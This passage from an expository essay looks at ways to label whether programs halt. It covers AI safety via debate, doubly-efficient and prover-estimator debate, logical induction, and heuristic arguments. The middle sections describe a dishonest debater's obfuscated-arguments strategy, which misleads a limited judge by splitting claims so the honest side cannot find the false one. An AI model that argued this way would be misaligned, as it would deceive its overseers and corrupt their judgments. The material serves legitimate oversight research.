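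This surrogate can still be much better than a time limit. In the earlier invented example, if the claimant can name a correct halting time for 20 of the 30 slow halters, the false labels fall from 30 to 10. The loop to 10^100 would be one of those 20. Its counter after k passes is k, so both players can write down any state without running the loop, and they need only 333 rounds.

The game does not help with every machine that halts slowly. The record six-state Turing machine runs for more steps than an enormously tall power tower of twos. Taking the logarithm removes only one two from the tower, so the game would still take far too many rounds to play.

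The game also gives the denier no way to prove that a program never halts. A trainer can let the denier offer a certificate of non-halting, such as a recurrent set, and leave the program unlabeled if neither player offers proof. Programs that would still have been falsely labeled then get no label.

### Debates with a limited length

Computer scientists studied competing players well before anyone used them to train AI systems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work from 1981 and 1997 on efficient judges who hear two all-powerful opponents, and to a 2013 paper on delegating computations to untrusted servers.

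Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed *AI safety via debate*, in which two AI systems argue about a question, a person judges the debate, and the winner gets the reward. They proved that a judge with little time can decide a very large class of problems this way if both debaters play perfectly. The class, PSPACE, contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question.

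Halting is not in PSPACE, because every problem in PSPACE is decidable and halting is not. The same obstacle applies to any ordinary debate whose maximum length we can compute from the program's text. A computer could check all possible exchanges up to that length and work out who wins with best play. If the winner always matched the truth about halting, this would decide halting, which is impossible. The dispute game avoids the obstacle only because t can have any number of digits. If the trainer allows at most 1,000 digits, the game settles "halts within 10^1,000 steps" instead of "halts".

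MIP\* = RE, a theorem from quantum computing that Ji, Natarajan and colleagues proved in 2020, looks like an exception. It is important for understanding what proof can do, but it gives a trainer no practical source of labels. In the theorem's setting, a judge with little time questions two players who cannot talk to each other. The players share entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate their answers in ways that ordinary players cannot. If a program halts, they can convince the judge of it in a short exchange, and if it never halts, they fail at least half the time whatever they do. Searching all strategies doesn't decide halting, because there is no computable limit on how much entanglement the best strategy needs. The scheme therefore requires players with unlimited resources, and a judge who isn't convinced can't tell a program that never halts from one that the players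 handled badly.

Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters have unlimited computation. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras presented in 2024, drops this assumption. An honest debater with limited computation can always win, but the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that a person could judge. For a run of 10^12 steps, the claimant would write out every state, the denier would point to a wrong one, and the judge would check only that step. Nobody could do this for the loop to 10^100, because the run is too long to write out.

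### When both players know there is a mistake but can't find it

A player can know the right answer and still lose. For example, a program might try 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors of a large number x, halting if it finds a divisor smaller than x and looping forever if it reaches x. If x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, a quick test shows that x is not prime, so both players know that the program halts. But nobody knows a fast way to find the divisor, and the widely used RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

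The claimant can name a t that is certainly large enough, but can't write down the program's final state, because that state includes the divisor the program found. So the denier wins, and the program gets a false label.

In a debate with more freedom, a dishonest player can deliberately exploit this difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe such a strategy for the question of whether x is prime. The dishonest player divides the candidate divisors into intervals and claims that each contains no divisor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest player can't tell which. When the honest player challenges an interval, the dishonest player divides it again and makes the same kind of claim about the smaller intervals. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments.

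Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a protocol that doesn't require the honest player to find the mistake. A *prover* breaks the question into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a person's judgment replaces the estimate. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it correctly identifies.

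Suppose the dishonest player is the prover and has divided the candidates into ten intervals, only one of which contains a divisor. The estimator gives each interval a 10 per cent chance. The prover doesn't know which interval contains the divisor, so it will probably pick one that doesn't, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover divides that interval into ten in the same way, the next error is about 0.01. The prover therefore earns very little, even though the estimator never finds the divisor.

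#### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can keep a dishonest prover's reward low while using not much more computation than the prover. But for an honest prover to win, the argument must be *stable*. This means that if each smaller claim's answer changes with at most a small probability e, the overall conclusion changes with probability at most r × e, where r is a fixed number that is smaller for more stable arguments.

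They illustrate this with a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Overturning the majority requires changing a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. If the studies to change are chosen at random, each favorable study changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion changes with certainty, so r is 4 regardless of the number of studies. An argument that fails if any one of a thousand claims is false would have an r of 1,000.

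The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from defining stability with conditional probabilities instead of each claim's overall probability.

A long program run doesn't fit this guarantee well. A claim about a stretch of steps is correct only if the claims about both halves are, so r is 2. With 40 rounds of halving, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/2^41, or about 5 × 10^-13. The estimator must keep a dishonest prover's extra reward below this, and the number of queries to the prover in the theorem grows with the inverse square of that extra reward. For a run of only 10^12 steps, that number is more than 10^24. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim efficiency gains only for arguments much more stable than this.

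The protocol rejects a correct argument that isn't stable, because it can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. The paper treats this as the safe kind of error. For a trainer who wants labels for halting, this means some programs that halt will be labeled "does not halt". The trainer can at least tell when this happens on a large scale, because the prover's average reward falls below a known threshold.

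### A market in which payment can wait

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before it can prove or refute them. The probabilities serve as prices. If the program gives a statement a probability of 0.7, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 70 cents, and the share is worth $1 if the statement is true.

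Meanwhile, a *deductive process* works through proofs in a theory T and releases a growing list of theorems. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A share pays when its statement appears on the list, and there is no deadline.

A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling each day based on the prices so far. Suppose the market offers "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof arrives, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains another 50 cents with each day's purchase. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

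The possible gains and losses depend on which combinations of truth values the released theorems still allow. A trader can therefore profit without a proof of any statement it holds shares in. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If T proves "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10, even if T can never prove either statement.

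A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit it using a strategy that takes polynomial time to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run such a market for any deductive process. Each day, the program combines a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars on day n. These gains add up to no more than $1, so neither the combined trader nor any of the traders that make it up can exploit the market.

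In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out that they designed logical inductors to meet only two requirements, being computable and being hard to exploit, and that the other properties follow from these.

#### The theorems about proofs and halting

Each theorem in the table is about an infinite sequence of statements or programs that some efficient method can write out one by one. As n grows, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches the value shown. All the theorems require T to be consistent.

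| What is true of every n | Statement with a price | Price approaches |
|---|---|---|
| T proves statement n | Statement n | 1 |
| T refutes statement n | Statement n | 0 |
| Program n halts | "Program n halts" | 1 |
| T proves that program n never halts | "Program n halts" | 0 |
| Program n never halts, whether or not T proves it | "Program n halts within f(n) steps", for any computable f | 0 |

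Garrabrant and colleagues call the result in the top two rows *provability induction*. The third row covers *halting patterns*, the fourth covers provable non-halting, and the last covers learning not to anticipate halting.

The programs can run for any length of time, because only their texts need to be easy to produce. Let program n generate the Goodstein sequence that starts from n. Peano arithmetic can prove that each of these programs halts, so in a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic the price of "program n halts" on day n approaches 1, even though Peano arithmetic can't prove that all of them halt.

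Always answering "halts" would also satisfy the third row, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, but it would fail the fourth. A market that priced every slow program at 0 would satisfy the fourth row but fail the third, so a fixed time limit can't satisfy both.

#### Why waiting for confirmation loses money

Suppose the market prices each Goodstein statement at 50 cents until its proof arrives. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1, and then buy a share in a later statement. The trader never has more than 50 cents at risk and gains 50 cents each time, so the total profit grows without limit.

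The same strategy works at 99 cents and gains 1 cent each time. In a market that no efficient trader can exploit, the price of statement n on day n must therefore be above 99 cents from some day on. The trader buys before the proof exists, so the price must also rise before then. This holds whether each proof takes a week or a million years, because the trader pays no interest while waiting and the shares never expire.

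This sketch leaves out the condition that the amount a trader buys must change gradually with the price. The condition is needed because the market has to find prices at which the traders' orders don't produce a profit. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, a statement such as "this statement's price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the theorems for traders that meet the condition.

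The same approach also covers the program used to prove that halting is undecidable. Program n computes the market's day-n price for "program n halts", halts if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise loops forever. Any system that must answer yes or no gets this program wrong. The market's price for it approaches 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

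#### Late labels and cut-off labels

Changing when and how a share pays would change what the market learns. In the table, a slow halter is a program that halts, but the deductive process confirms this only long after a deadline. Logical induction uses the rule in the top row, and the other rules are variations for comparison.

| How a share in "this program halts" pays | Price that traders support for slow halters | Similar treatment in training |
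|---|---|---|
| $1 on confirmation, however late | Close to $1 | A label that arrives late |
| Nothing if the deadline passes without confirmation | Close to 0 | Timeouts labeled "does not halt" |
| Money back if the deadline passes without confirmation | Any price | Timeouts dropped |
| $1 on confirmation, multiplied by g for each day of waiting | Close to 0 if the wait is long | Discounted reward |

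Cutting off a label therefore changes what the market is rewarded for predicting, while delaying it does not. If a share expires, the right prediction is whether the program halts before the deadline, and moving the deadline changes only which programs the market gets wrong. When shares stay open, the market does best to predict whether confirmation will ever come. Its answers may still be wrong for a long time, as in the earlier examples of guesses that settle in the limit, but the payments don't reward it for staying wrong.

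A trainer could imitate this by recording the model's prediction for every program that times out, continuing to run the programs and search for proofs, and rewarding or penalizing each prediction once its program is resolved. Until then, the prediction would count as neither right nor wrong. Proofs matter more than runs here because they can settle programs that would take too long to run, like the loop to 10^100.

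But any real training run has to end. Programs still unresolved when it ends have given the model no signal, just as if the trainer had dropped them. The model can do well on them only if they resemble slower programs whose results arrived in time.

### What the market does not settle

All these theorems concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if its price for statement n is close to the right value by day n, for all sufficiently large n. They put no limit on how large n may have to be before this holds. If you take a logical inductor and set every price on day 23 to 0, it is still a logical inductor. So no test over a finite number of days can show whether a market is a logical inductor.

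There can't be a general guarantee of how quickly theorems' prices approach 1 either. Suppose we could compute, for every theorem of T and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. To find out whether T proves a statement, we could search for a proof and at the same time look for a day on which the price was lower than the guarantee allows. If T proves the statement, the first search succeeds. If not, the price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. Provability would therefore be decidable, which is impossible for theories that can describe computations.

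The theorems also require an efficient method that produces a sequence with a consistent pattern. If some programs in the sequence halt and others don't, the market may learn only how often they halt. Suppose T can settle every program in the sequence, 7.5 per cent of them halt, and no efficient strategy can pick out a group with a different rate. The price for each program then approaches 7.5 cents. Like the earlier estimates of how many timeouts halt, this price gives the share of halting programs without identifying any of them.

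Statements that T can neither prove nor refute are a more lasting problem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these statements settle strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of one fell towards 0, a trader with $1 could buy a share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. T cannot refute the statement, so the shares might all be worth $1 each. The trader could gain without limit while risking at most $1.

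In the limit, a price of exactly 1 means that T proves the statement, and a price of exactly 0 means that T refutes it. These prices reflect provability in T, not truth. For example, the program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic never halts if Peano arithmetic is consistent, but in a market over Peano arithmetic, the price of "it halts" settles above 0. The market does learn not to expect a halt within f(n) steps, for any computable function f. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it will treat some very slow programs the same way, even though they do halt.

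A price between 0 and 1 does not establish which answer is true. The theorems don't even imply that a true but unprovable statement ends up with a higher price than its negation. A trainer who trusts an additional axiom can condition the market's probabilities on it, which gives a logical inductor for the stronger theory, but that theory still leaves other statements undecided.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it uses resources inefficiently. The algorithm shows that a computable system can learn from payments that have no deadline, but it gives little guidance on how well a neural network would learn from a few years of late labels.

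### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often have reasons to believe a statement they can't prove, such as the coin-toss estimate that Antihydra will almost certainly never halt. A logical inductor might assign a low probability to its halting by following patterns in earlier cases, but the coin-toss estimate comes from an argument about the machine itself.

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose making such reasoning systematic. They look for a procedure that estimates a mathematical quantity from a set of *heuristic arguments* about it. The procedure would treat parts of a problem as unrelated until it was given an argument that they were connected, and would then revise its estimate. A new argument can therefore overturn a heuristic conclusion, whereas no further argument can invalidate a valid proof.

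The Alignment Research Center has since worked on narrower versions of this goal. In 2025, it published a conjecture about random reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3n bits without losing information. In a typical circuit, about 2^n of the inputs that end in n zeros produce outputs that also end in n zeros. If a circuit had no such inputs, that would be an enormous coincidence unless the circuit's structure explained it. The conjecture is that every circuit with no such inputs has a short explanation that an efficient program can check, and that the same program would reject every proposed explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits.

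Later in 2025, the center turned to estimating a neural network's average output from its weights. It aims to match or beat the accuracy of running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. In early 2026, it released very small trained networks as test cases.

This work concerns circuits and networks and doesn't yet provide a general way to label programs. If it did, a trainer could give machines like Antihydra a probability instead of leaving them unlabeled. The labels' reliability would depend on the assumption that nothing important had been overlooked. Blanchard and colleagues' warning about coin-toss models applies here too.
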